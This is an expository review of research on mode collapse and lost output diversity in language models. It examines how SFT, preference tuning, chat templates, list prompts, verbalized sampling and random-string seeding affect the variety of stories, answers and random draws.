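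Training on varied data should make a model's output more varied, if narrow data is what narrowed it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found evidence for this outside fiction. They divided the chance that two answers from a model match by the chance that two answers from the target population match. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half the population's effective number of answers. Three of the four chat models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on enough real people's replies to three large surveys, all four models had ratios close to 1.

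On programming problems, where variety was measured by the similarity of solutions instead of exact matches, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64. Some models were therefore more varied than the human programmers. In this experiment, SFT moved the typical ratio towards 1 from both sides, narrowing some models and widening others depending on how their variety compared with that of the data.

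Skobelev and colleagues also prove that this has to happen if a model learns its data well enough. The difference between the two matching chances can't exceed $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the target's. This limit is useful for short answers, where a $D$ of 0.01 means the chances differ by at most 0.1. It doesn't help with whole stories, because errors add up across tokens. An average error of 0.01 per token over 500 tokens makes $D$ equal to 5, which puts the limit at about 2.2, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Their experiments also started from models already tuned for chat, so they show that SFT can restore variety, but not what it does to a base model.

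The same idea can be applied to preference pairs. In Diverse Preference Optimization (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues chose an unusual answer from the good ones as the preferred answer and a common answer from the poor ones as the rejected answer. They reported more varied stories than with ordinary preference tuning, at similar quality. As with SFT, the effect on variety seems to depend on which answers the training data favors as well as on the training method.

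### How RLHF got the blame

The view that RLHF causes mode collapse goes back at least to an online essay published in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay was about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model descended from GPT-3, which often gave almost the same answer every time to questions that the base model answered in many ways. The essay attributed this to RLHF. It also raised the question of why a fairly small amount of tuning had narrowed the answers even to requests quite unlike those in the tuning data. One reader suggested that the model had learned to give its most likely answer wherever it could.

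OpenAI later clarified that it had trained this model with SFT, not RLHF, using answers written by people and model outputs that human labelers had given the highest possible score. The essay described a real effect but attributed it to the wrong method. It was still partly right about the role of human judgement, because people's ratings determined which model outputs were used to train it.

Stories provide further evidence of this narrowing. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) analyses 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and finds that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different points of view. It attributes this to overfitting during alignment, but comparing finished models can't confirm the cause.

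### What "preference-tuned" can mean

Comparing only a base model with a preference-tuned one can't show that preference tuning caused the differences between them, because earlier training stages may have contributed. In Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety in stories came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference tuning. Measured by embedding distance, SFT accounts for 88% of the total fall in the Think line and 78% in the Instruct line.

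Preferences may also have contributed to the variety Olmo 3 lost during SFT. QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT models that wrote the SFT examples were already tuned. If that tuning had narrowed their answers, Olmo 3 could have picked up the narrowness by imitating them. The stage results show when Olmo 3 lost its variety, but not where the narrowness originally came from.

In Olmo 3, SFT came first and left DPO less variety to remove, so DPO's small share of the loss doesn't show that it would be harmless if applied directly to a base model. A cleaner experiment would use SFT to train a base model on stories by thousands of different people, then continue with and without preference pairs, and train another copy of the base model on the pairs alone. None of the story studies above includes all of these versions.

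## Counting variety only among good outputs

Some of a base model's variety comes from output that nobody would want. If it answered three requests for a story with a list of story ideas, one sentence repeated forty times and an advertisement, those answers would count as highly varied. The Olmo 3 base model's stories were much more varied than those of the finished models, but they lost about 97% of the comparisons. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety has little practical value without quality, so researchers should count it only among good outputs. They report that tuned models score higher than base models when variety is counted this way.

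### What counts as good, and as different

Shypula and colleagues tested 19 models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The set included the base models, Tulu versions trained with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, and Meta's chat models.

Their first task was programming, where a computer can check the results. They took 108 problems from programming competitions and removed the goal from each, leaving a description of the input, an example and an empty function. A model could write any function that accepted the input. For example, it could print the square of a number or count how many times the number can be halved before it falls below 1. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on every test, even if their code differed.

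The simplest version of their measure, *effective semantic diversity*, is a count. For $K$ attempts at one task, it is

$$\frac{\text{number of different valid outputs}}{K}$$

If 20 of a model's 32 programs are valid, and those 20 do eight different things, the model scores 8/32, or 0.25. This score tends to fall as $K$ grows, because more of the new programs do the same things as earlier ones. Shypula and colleagues therefore also use a version that averages over all pairs of outputs. A pair scores 1 if both outputs are valid and different, and 0 if both are valid and the same or if neither is valid. A pair with only one valid output scores 1 under the rule in the paper's main text but 0 under the rule in its appendix. The appendix's rule suits the purpose better, since a broken program adds nothing useful to a working one.

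For stories, they used 100 premises from WritingPrompts and had GPT-4.1-mini act as the judge. Their rubric for creative writing has six criteria, each scored from 1 to 10: readability, relevance to the prompt, narrative elements such as imagery and dialogue, spelling and presentation, plot, and originality. The total divided by 60 gives a story's quality $q$, so even gibberish gets 0.1. The judge also scored how much two stories had in common, which gives their similarity. The score for a pair of stories $a$ and $b$ is

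$$q(a)\times q(b)\times\bigl(1-\text{similarity}(a,b)\bigr)$$

There is no cut-off between good and bad stories here. A weak story simply lowers the score of every pair it belongs to.

### Sixteen stories from each of two models

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of measure, as an invented example shows. A base model writes 16 stories, and the four good ones are all different. A tuned model also writes 16, and the 14 good ones are variations on four plots, in groups of 4, 4, 3 and 3. Each set of 16 stories contains 120 pairs.

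| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Good stories | 4 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Distinct good stories | 4 | 4 |
| Pairs of good stories that differ | 6 of 6 (100%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| All pairs that are both good and different | 6 of 120 (5%) | 73 of 120 (61%) |

The tuned model's 14 good stories make 91 pairs, of which 18 share a plot and 73 don't. The base model scores higher if we look only at good stories, the tuned model scores higher if we look at all pairs, and the two tie on the number of distinct good stories. Under the main text's rule for mixed pairs, the tuned model would still score higher over all pairs, with 84% to the base model's 45%.

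Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their programming results. Among valid programs only, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models, with an effect size of −1.31 (the averages were 1.31 standard deviations apart). With failures included, the preference-tuned models scored higher on variety, with an effect size of 0.77, because they produced enough extra working programs to outweigh the repetition. Shypula and colleagues report the comparison among valid outputs only for programs, so the same may not hold for their stories.

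The relevant row of the table depends on what the user does with the failures. For someone who can easily discard them, the number of distinct good outputs per attempt matters most, and the two invented models are equal on that measure. A test suite can easily filter out broken programs, but filtering stories takes a lot of work because someone has to read them, as the editors of *I Am Code* did with their 10,000 poems.

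The result also depends on the number of attempts. A user who reads four of the sixteen stories at random will find an average of 2.7 distinct good ones from the tuned model and one from the base model. With many more attempts, the base model could produce more distinct good stories. If the tuned model can produce only four plots, it will still have only four after 160 attempts, while the base model will have written about 40 good stories, possibly all different. Shypula and colleagues stopped at 32 programs per task, and they suggest using larger samples to test whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

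### The scores for stories

In the paper's tests on the WritingPrompts stories, the tuned models together had higher effective diversity than their base models (effect size 1.50). The preference-tuned models also had higher effective diversity than the SFT models (effect size 1.54), even though their stories were much more alike by the judge's ratings when quality was not counted.

An appendix lists the individual scores. The table below averages them over the paper's three prompt styles: a plain request, one with two examples, and one with two examples and step-by-step reasoning. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more effective diversity.

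| Pretrained model | Base | Tulu, SFT | Tulu, DPO | Tulu, reinforcement learning | Meta's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.8 | 12.3 | 13.4 | – | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | – | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 18.8 and 19.3 (two versions) | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.3 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 7.5 |

The Tulu results support the main claim. The models scored higher than their base model in 30 of 33 comparisons with the same prompt, often by a factor of two.

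Meta's chat models, by contrast, scored below their own base models in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the judge found their stories more alike than the base models' in all 12. With the plain prompt, the judge rated their stories higher for quality than the base models', which put the two Llama 2 chat models slightly ahead. With examples in the prompt, their quality scores mostly fell below the base models' too. Even with the plain prompt, stories by Meta's 8B chat model averaged only 37 out of 100 for quality, compared with 89 for the Tulu DPO model made from the same base. That is a surprisingly large gap between two chat models, so perhaps the prompts or their format didn't suit Meta's. Until someone explains the gap, the story results are good evidence about Tulu but weak evidence about tuned models in general.

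The listed scores also show no clear benefit from preference tuning over SFT. DPO models beat SFT models in 6 of 12 comparisons and reinforcement learning models beat them in 4 of 9, as one would expect if preference tuning made no difference. But the paper's tests found a clear advantage for both types of preference-tuned model. The scores and the tests seem to cover the same stories, so at least one set of results is probably wrong. In a smaller follow-up with ten prompts for each kind of writing, the preference-tuned models had a moderate advantage over SFT in creative and argumentative writing (effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.49) and no clear advantage in brainstorming.

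The separate scores for quality and difference may explain why preference tuning changes the total so little. For Llama 3.1 8B with the plain prompt, SFT raised average quality from 32 to 59 and lowered the average difference between stories only from 70 to 60, so effective diversity doubled. DPO then raised quality to 89 but cut the difference to 31, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out.

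The balance between quality and variety depends on the formula. Because a pair's score multiplies the two stories' qualities, doubling every story's quality has the same effect as making the stories four times as different. With the plain prompt, the Llama 3.1 70B base model averaged 56 for quality and 60 for difference, while the DPO model averaged 90 and 25. Their effective diversity was almost identical, at 18.0 and 17.9. If quality counted once instead of twice, the base model would lead by roughly 34 to 22. The paper doesn't show that readers weigh quality and variety the way the formula does, so when scores are close, a different weighting could easily change which model leads.

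### Bias in the quality judge

All the story scores depend on how the judge rates quality. If it marks down unusual stories, the scores will understate the variety among base models' good stories.

For Llama 3.1 8B with the plain prompt, the base model would have matched the SFT model's effective diversity if the judge had given the base model's stories 46 for quality instead of 32. That is a big correction, and many of those stories were probably bad by any standard, but a smaller bias in the judge could account for part of the gap.

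There are several reasons to suspect one. Under the rubric, a story needs a hook, a conflict, a crisis, rising and falling action and a resolution, so a story that deliberately has no plot will lose marks. GPT-4.1-mini is itself a tuned model, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that model judges favor text resembling their own. Stories by other tuned models are more likely to resemble its writing than a base model's stories are. Using human judges might not solve the problem, because people's preferences among the poems in West and Potts's contest were unrelated to their ratings of originality. However, the rubric does reward originality and the avoidance of clichés, but only as one of six criteria.

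A direct test would give judges pairs of stories that experts consider equally good, one conventional and one strange, and see which gets the higher score. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, then compared the average ratings with scores from language models, reward models and model judges. The models' scores matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality, and also when the human raters disagreed. The researchers worry that if people like two answers equally but a reward model scores one much higher, training will push the language model towards that one and make the other rarer for no good reason.

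This mechanism is plausible, but the drop in agreement is weak evidence for it. Correlations usually fall when the items are more alike, even if the judge is as accurate as before. For example, if a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings across all answers, the correlation will fall to about 0.35 among answers whose human ratings are half as spread out. Disagreement between people can also lower the correlation, because it makes the average ratings less reliable. The study also didn't test whether unusual answers got lower scores. It is reasonable to suspect a bias against unusual work, but none of these studies measured it.

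Random numbers don't need a judge of quality, because any whole number from 0 to 10 is a valid answer and anything else is invalid. West and Potts compared only valid numbers, so a base model that often failed to give one wasted some requests, but those failures couldn't make its valid numbers look more random. The objection about quality is therefore serious for stories but barely applies to the number results.

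### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

Measuring variety also requires a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, and that different models often resemble one another. They called this an "artificial hivemind" and warned that it could narrow human creativity in the long run. They collected 26,000 real requests from users and had many models answer a sample of them 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8. Their main results don't compare base models with tuned versions, so they can't show how much tuning contributed to the similarity.

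Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence, partly with answers that Jiang and colleagues shared. They began with the best-known example, a set of metaphors about time written by 25 models, which Jiang and colleagues had described as forming two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers to the same prompt from 43 of the original study's other models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%. In 750 answers from 15 different models, most of them newer, the figures were 80.5% and 13.6%. Both sets had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

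This correction hardly makes the models look more creative. Some of the 750 answers listed several metaphors to choose from, which adds rare ones to the count. Among the 617 that gave a single metaphor, the order-1 effective number was only 1.86. However, of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, food and the internet, time produced the least variety within each model.

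The re-examination's more damaging criticism concerns the threshold of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically have a similarity of only about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that, because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs that answer the same prompt but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. In the original study, at least 61% of same-prompt pairs were above 0.8, about two to three times the share, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

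The same problem may affect measurements of base models, in the opposite direction. If two different ideas on one subject usually have a similarity of 0.7, a set of answers averaging 0.4 may include many that are off the subject. These figures depend on the embedding, so the 0.7 figure can't be applied directly to the Olmo 3 stories. But researchers could estimate a similar floor for any embedding and use it to check whether a base model's extra variety comes from different stories or from text unrelated to the premise.

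Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the conclusion that only changes to training can solve the problem, because Jiang and colleagues based it on the failure of a single sampling method. They don't dispute that the hivemind exists, and the 15 models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average similarity of 0.805 between answers to the same prompt, about the same as in the original study.

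Neither study has human answers to compare with the models'. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so most of the time may be repeating a human habit or exaggerating it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through a crowdsourcing service, but they suspected that language models had written most submissions and didn't use them. Base models could help show whether a habit is exaggerated. If a base model chose a river half the time and its tuned version did so nine times in ten, tuning would have exaggerated the habit. Comparing only the answers that are metaphors about time would keep the base model's failures out of the result.

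## Does a different prompt close the gap?

When West and Potts compared a base model with its tuned versions, the prompts differed as well as the training. The base model received bare text, while the tuned models received text in chat templates, and Llama-Instruct also had a system message (an instruction that comes before the conversation). West and Potts sometimes wrote the first few words of a tuned model's reply so a program could find the answer more easily.

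Bare text could make a base model look more random than it is. "Generate a random integer" might open a programming exercise, a maths worksheet or the rules of a game. Suppose the three are equally likely, and in each the model outputs one number half the time and each of ten others 5% of the time. If the most common number is different in each, no number comes up more than 20% of the time overall, but anyone who knew the kind of document could guess the number half the time. A template removes most of this uncertainty because the next text has to be an assistant's reply.

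A bare prompt could also hold a base model back. The model would probably produce better random numbers after a page of dice rolls than after a command, and it might write better poems after the contents of a poetry magazine. A plain command suits tuned models much better than base models because developers train tuned models on direct requests.

Running the tuned models without their templates and giving the base model several different framings would help settle this. West and Potts report neither control. Other researchers have tried both, though on different models and tasks.

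### Tuned models without their templates

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five tuned models on nine tasks, first with the full chat template and then with only the text of the request. In six tasks, the models answered questions, wrote sentences from given words or finished stories. They responded to each of 512 prompts ten times, and the researchers measured embedding distance. In the other three tasks, the models wrote news items or recommended places and books, 1,024 times per task. GPT-4o labelled each output with its topic, place or title, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels.

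Output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The table shows the embedding distances for two of the story tasks, WritingPrompts and ROCStory (a collection of short everyday stories).

| Model | WritingPrompts, template | WritingPrompts, bare | ROCStory, template | ROCStory, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
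| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Dropping the template raised the distance by 18% to 37% on WritingPrompts and by 42% to 122% on ROCStory. But variety depended on more than the template. On WritingPrompts, the Tulu model, which had only been through SFT, was more varied with its template than any of the other four models were without theirs.

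The labels also changed. In one test, nearly all the news items a model wrote with the template were about science, while those it wrote from the bare request covered sport, health, politics and other subjects. The general size of the label differences is unclear, because Yun and colleagues define the label score so that it can't exceed 1 but list some values above 4.

Three of the models were also tested with two intermediate prompts. One kept the layout of the template but replaced the special markers with meaningless ones. The other dropped the markers and kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both gave less variety than the bare request. Apparently, anything that looks like a conversation reduces variety in these models, so swapping one template for another is unlikely to help much.

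More variety is not necessarily an improvement. Without a template, a tuned model may continue the request instead of answering it, as a base model often does, and embedding distance counts those failures as variety. Yun and colleagues don't describe filtering them out. Some of their other results suggest that the problem is real. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with SFT inside a template, then ran it on standard tests with and without the template. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

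| Test | Base model | Tuned, template | Tuned, bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC273) | 81.7 | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 |

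On every test, the tuned model's score was closer to the base model's without the template than with it, although the difference on MMLU was negligible. Dropping the template seems to undo some of the tuning's effects, both good and bad. The extra variety in the stories may therefore be the base model's variety returning, along with its failed stories. Yun and colleagues also had the model answer 805 general questions up to 32 times each, and a reward model picked the best answer. The templated answers won at every number of attempts.

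The extra variety could also come from the mismatch between training and use, since the model had only seen instructions inside a template during SFT. To check this, the researchers trained another copy on the same examples as plain text and prompted it with plain text. On WritingPrompts its embedding distance was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the first copy with its template and 0.55 without it. On ROCStory the figures were 0.40, 0.36 and 0.47. Most of the gain therefore remained on WritingPrompts, but only a smaller part remained on ROCStory. The plain-text copy also answered the 805 questions better than the templated one, which suggests that a developer could keep some of this variety without losing quality. The test used one small model after SFT, so the result may not hold after preference tuning.

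Asking for creativity inside the template was less reliable than dropping the template. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the request raised the embedding distance of WritingPrompts stories only from 0.33 to 0.34, while dropping the template raised it to 0.48. The request worked much better for news and travel, but it made book recommendations less than half as varied by the label score.

Yun and colleagues didn't measure the variety of any base model, so we can't tell directly how much of the gap between base and tuned models comes from the template. A rough estimate is possible for stories. The finished Olmo 3 Instruct model had an embedding distance of 0.20 on WritingPrompts premises, compared with 0.54 for its base model. A gain of 18% to 37% would bring the tuned model to between 0.24 and 0.28, about half the base model's figure. The proportions may not hold for other models or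 embeddings, but on this evidence the template accounts for a minority of the gap.

### Base models with examples

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) changed the base model's prompt instead. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Meta's chat version on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. The base model received either the question alone or a prompt that added instructions and three worked examples.

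Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of answers, Lake and colleagues divided the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words across the two. GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Questions | Measure | Base, question only | Base, with examples | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Word overlap | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Controversial | Helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
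| Open-ended | Word overlap | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Open-ended | Helpfulness | 3.08 | 4.34 | 4.94 |

The longer prompt made the base model's answers far more helpful and more alike. Without any training, it closed about a third of the gap in overlap on the controversial questions and more than half on the open-ended ones. Some of the added overlap may come from length, because the answers to the controversial questions grew from 37 words to 203 on average, and longer answers on one subject tend to share more words. Even so, a base model's lead in variety depends on how much guidance its prompt gives about what to write. A comparison is likely to show a larger gap if the base model gets a bare question than if it gets examples.

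Lake and colleagues then tried to get the base model to reproduce the chat model's answers. Their most successful prompt contained example questions, each with the chat model's answer and a summary of that answer. For the new question, it included only a summary of the chat model's answer. The base model answered five times, and the researchers kept the answer closest to the chat model's. On the open-ended questions, the average overlap was 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 between two of the chat model's answers. On the controversial questions, it was 0.31, compared with 0.36.

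This comparison favors the base model, because it sets the best of five attempts against an average pair. The summary also supplied the content, so the experiment shows that a base model can write an answer like the chat model's when given what to say, but not that it would choose that content by itself. Still, Lake and colleagues make a good case that tuning mostly selects from what a base model could already write.

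Their account of the lost variety is also more favourable to tuning than most. When the base model's answers to a controversial question differed, it was often because some were yes and others no. The chat model usually gave both sides in one answer, and the information it left out tended to be unhelpful. So for these questions, much of the variety that had been spread across answers was now within each one. This can't happen in the same way with stories or jokes, since a reader who wants five different stories can't get them from one.

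For creative work, the more important question is whether a tuned model can still write what its base model would have written. Tuning could remove the ability to write some kinds of story, or it could only make those stories much less likely, in which case the right prompt should bring them back. The thousands of rhymes that tuned models can produce but rarely use suggest the second. With random numbers, a tuned model can write a 4 but can't do so about as often as it should across separate requests, so a prompt helps only if it corrects the frequencies.

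### Asking for many answers at once

The simplest prompt for restoring variety asks for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of each request, such as one for a memoir title. The first version asked for a single answer, the second for two different answers, and the third for every answer the model could think of. They repeated each prompt until they had 50 answers, at temperature 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens.

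A classifier then decided which answers were really different, and a reward model scored their quality from 1 to 10. The researchers combined the two in a measure called diversity coverage, which adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides the total by the maximum possible, that of 50 distinct answers with perfect scores. The table gives averages over their test requests, with a model chosen at random from 18 tuned models for each request.

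| Prompt | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for all answers doubled the number of distinct ones and lowered their average quality by about a quarter. On another set of requests, the average answer was also about two thirds shorter. Quality fell as each list went on, as you would expect if the model uses its best ideas first. Someone who will read the whole list and pick a favourite gains from the extra answers, but someone who needs one good answer does better with the first prompt.

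The researchers also found that no model was best for every request, so they trained a program to choose a model for each one. With the list prompt, this raised diversity coverage from 23.8% for the best single model to 26.3%, a smaller gain than many users would get just by asking for a list.

All 18 models had been tuned, so the study doesn't show whether listing makes a tuned model as varied as its base model. A fair test would have the base model write lists too, since that might also make its answers more varied. This would be easy to do by starting a numbered list for it to continue.

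### Why a list is not a set of draws

Each answer in a list depends on the ones before it, because the model has them in its context and avoids repeating them. Tuned models do this when they list random numbers.

Suppose a model asked for one joke tells joke A 70% of the time and jokes B, C and D 10% of the time each. Four separate requests will produce four different jokes only when each comes up once, and the chance of that is

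$$4!\times 0.7\times 0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1\approx 0.017$$

On average, the four requests will produce about two different jokes, while a request for a list of four can produce all of them every time. The list shows that the model can produce all four jokes, but not that A is seven times as common as any of the others. If the user wanted the model's natural frequencies, the list would be badly wrong. If the user wanted the four jokes to be equally common, the list would have the right jokes, but someone would still have to choose one at random, because always taking the first would probably mean always taking A.

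Lists from separate requests can also overlap. With the "all answers" prompt, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.4 answers per reply, so Liu and colleagues needed about seven replies to collect 50 answers, of which an average of 27.0 were distinct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.2 answers per reply and 24.2 distinct answers out of 50. Asking once for 50 answers would prevent some of this repetition, but the later answers would probably be worse, because quality fell as the lists went on.

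A list therefore helps most when one person uses all of it. It helps much less when a thousand people each ask for a joke and read only the first one, or when a player has to hide somewhere unpredictable every round.

### Asking for probabilities too

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the user prompts a model for several answers and a probability for each. A request for coffee jokes might return five jokes marked 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A program can then pick one at random, using those probabilities as weights. The method is meant to get a wider range of jokes, and estimates of how common each is, from a model that usually repeats one joke.

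The probabilities the model writes are part of its text, and they need not match the next-token probabilities used to sample that text. If a program makes the final draw, the randomness comes from the program. The draw can then be perfectly random, but only among the jokes on the list.

In the joke experiment by Zhang and colleagues, most of the added variety came from asking for five jokes, and the probabilities added a little more. Liu and colleagues found that the probabilities helped even less. They tested two ways of asking for a list, one in the user's message and one in a system message based on the verbalized sampling prompt, each with and without probabilities. The table shows diversity coverage after 50 answers, as a percentage. "Fixed" questions have a known set of answers, such as the countries of North America, and "open" requests don't.

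| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, open | GPT-4o, fixed | GPT-4o, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User message, list | 88.6 | 10.0 | 89.8 | 11.0 |
| User message, list with probabilities | 89.8 | 9.2 | 84.3 | 8.7 |
| System message, list | 72.0 | 8.9 | 68.1 | 7.3 |
| System message, list with probabilities | 79.2 | 9.1 | 68.6 | 7.3 |

Asking for probabilities in the user's message helped slightly in one column and hurt in the other three. Asking for them in the system message helped in three columns and made no difference in the fourth, but asking for a plain list in the user's message still did better in all four. The wording and position of the request for a list mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities.

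The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the joke figures measure only variety, while diversity coverage also falls if the answers get worse. The joke prompts also asked for five answers instead of all possible ones. Both sets of results suggest that asking for a list accounts for most of the improvement. Liu and colleagues report only the combined score for these prompts, so it isn't clear whether asking for probabilities reduced the number of distinct answers, their quality or both. Neither their tests nor the joke experiment included a base model, so the results don't show how much of the lost variety the method recovers.

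### Writing a random string first

A list doesn't help much when each request needs a single unpredictable answer. Misaki and Akiba designed String Seed of Thought for that case. It prompts the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. The prompt doesn't specify how to use the string, so the procedure may differ between replies. For example, a model with four options might add up the character codes in its string, divide the total by four and use the remainder to pick an option.

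*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that the strings themselves are far from random. The researchers asked six models for 16-character strings drawn from a set of 95 characters, and collected 1,000 strings from each model. All six favoured some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters, "K7mP9xQ2".

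Choosing some characters more often than others shouldn't by itself bias the answer much. Suppose 70% of a model's characters have odd codes, and it answers yes if the sum of all sixteen codes is odd. If the characters are independent, the chance of a yes is within 0.0001 percentage points of 50%. Even if the first eight characters never changed, the chance would stay within 0.04 percentage points of 50%. The method fails when whole strings repeat, when the characters depend heavily on one another, or when the model uses only a small part of the string or makes arithmetic mistakes. Counting how often each character appears can't show which of these causes is responsible.

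Guo and colleagues also tested the method on five models and five distributions, including the bell curve. They compared the share of a model's draws below each value with the share that should have been below it, and measured the largest gap. A perfect match has a gap of 0, and 200 fair draws have a gap below about 0.096 in 95% of cases. Writing a string first reduced the average gap in 19 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to draw evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the gap fell from 0.72 to 0.24, a large improvement but still far too large for fair draws.

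Qwen3.5-9B also had mixed results on the two practical tasks that Zhao and colleagues used. Asked directly for multiple-choice questions, it put the correct answer at C in 63.9% of them and at A in 3.3%. With a random string, the figures were 37.6% and 14.9%. But when it described people in coats, the string made the balance of men and women worse and did not improve the spread of colours.

Guo and colleagues propose a method with two strings, which they call Dual-Seed Comparison. The model writes both strings, shuffles each one and compares them character by character. It writes 1 where the first string has the character with the higher code, and 0 otherwise. If both characters come independently from the same lopsided distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, so the lopsidedness cancels out. Ties count as 0, which leaves a small bias:

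$$P(1)=\frac{1-P(\text{tie})}{2}$$

If the characters match one time in ten, for example, a 1 comes up 45% of the time. The model reads the sixteen digits as a binary number, divides it by $2^{16}$ to get a value between 0 and 1, and converts that value into a draw from the required distribution. A shorter version for multiple-choice questions uses only two digits, enough to choose among four positions.

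This gave the smallest gap in 24 of the 25 combinations. The average gap was below 0.096 in 12 of them, including all five for Qwen3.5-27B but none of those for Claude Opus 4.6. In the multiple-choice task, each position held the correct answer between 24.1% and 26.2% of the time. The coat colours improved too, though brown still appeared in only 5.4% of descriptions instead of 14.3%. However, the replies are much longer and involve several steps of arithmetic, any of which can go wrong.

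Most of the remaining error had arisen by the time the model finished writing and comparing the strings. The error fell further when a program supplied the strings instead. The most reliable randomness came from outside the model, as it did when the model was allowed to run code.

These tests cover numbers and categories, so they don't show whether a random string makes stories or jokes more varied, or how it affects their quality. A string could help a model choose among ten plots it has already listed, but it can't add a new one. The tests also didn't include a base model, so they don't show how a tuned model with two strings compares with a base model with none.

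## Do different sampling settings close the gap?

Lowering a model's temperature makes its common answers more common and its rare ones rarer. Preference tuning often seems to do the same. If that were its only effect, users could reverse it by raising the temperature. In the standard mathematical description of preference tuning, a certain bias among raters would have exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature.

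### Tuning as a lower temperature

Preference tuning tries to raise the average reward $r$ that a model's answers earn, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. For the possible answers $y$ to one prompt, training looks for the probabilities $p(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This requires $r(y)-\beta\ln\bigl(p(y)/p_{\text{base}}(y)\bigr)$ to be the same for every answer, so

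$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y)\propto p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Now suppose the raters have a typicality bias, so they prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts. If $q(y)$ is an answer's quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, the reward is $q(y)+\alpha\ln p_{\text{base}}(y)$, and the formula becomes

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y)\propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

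When all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels out, so the tuned model is the base model at a temperature of $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$.

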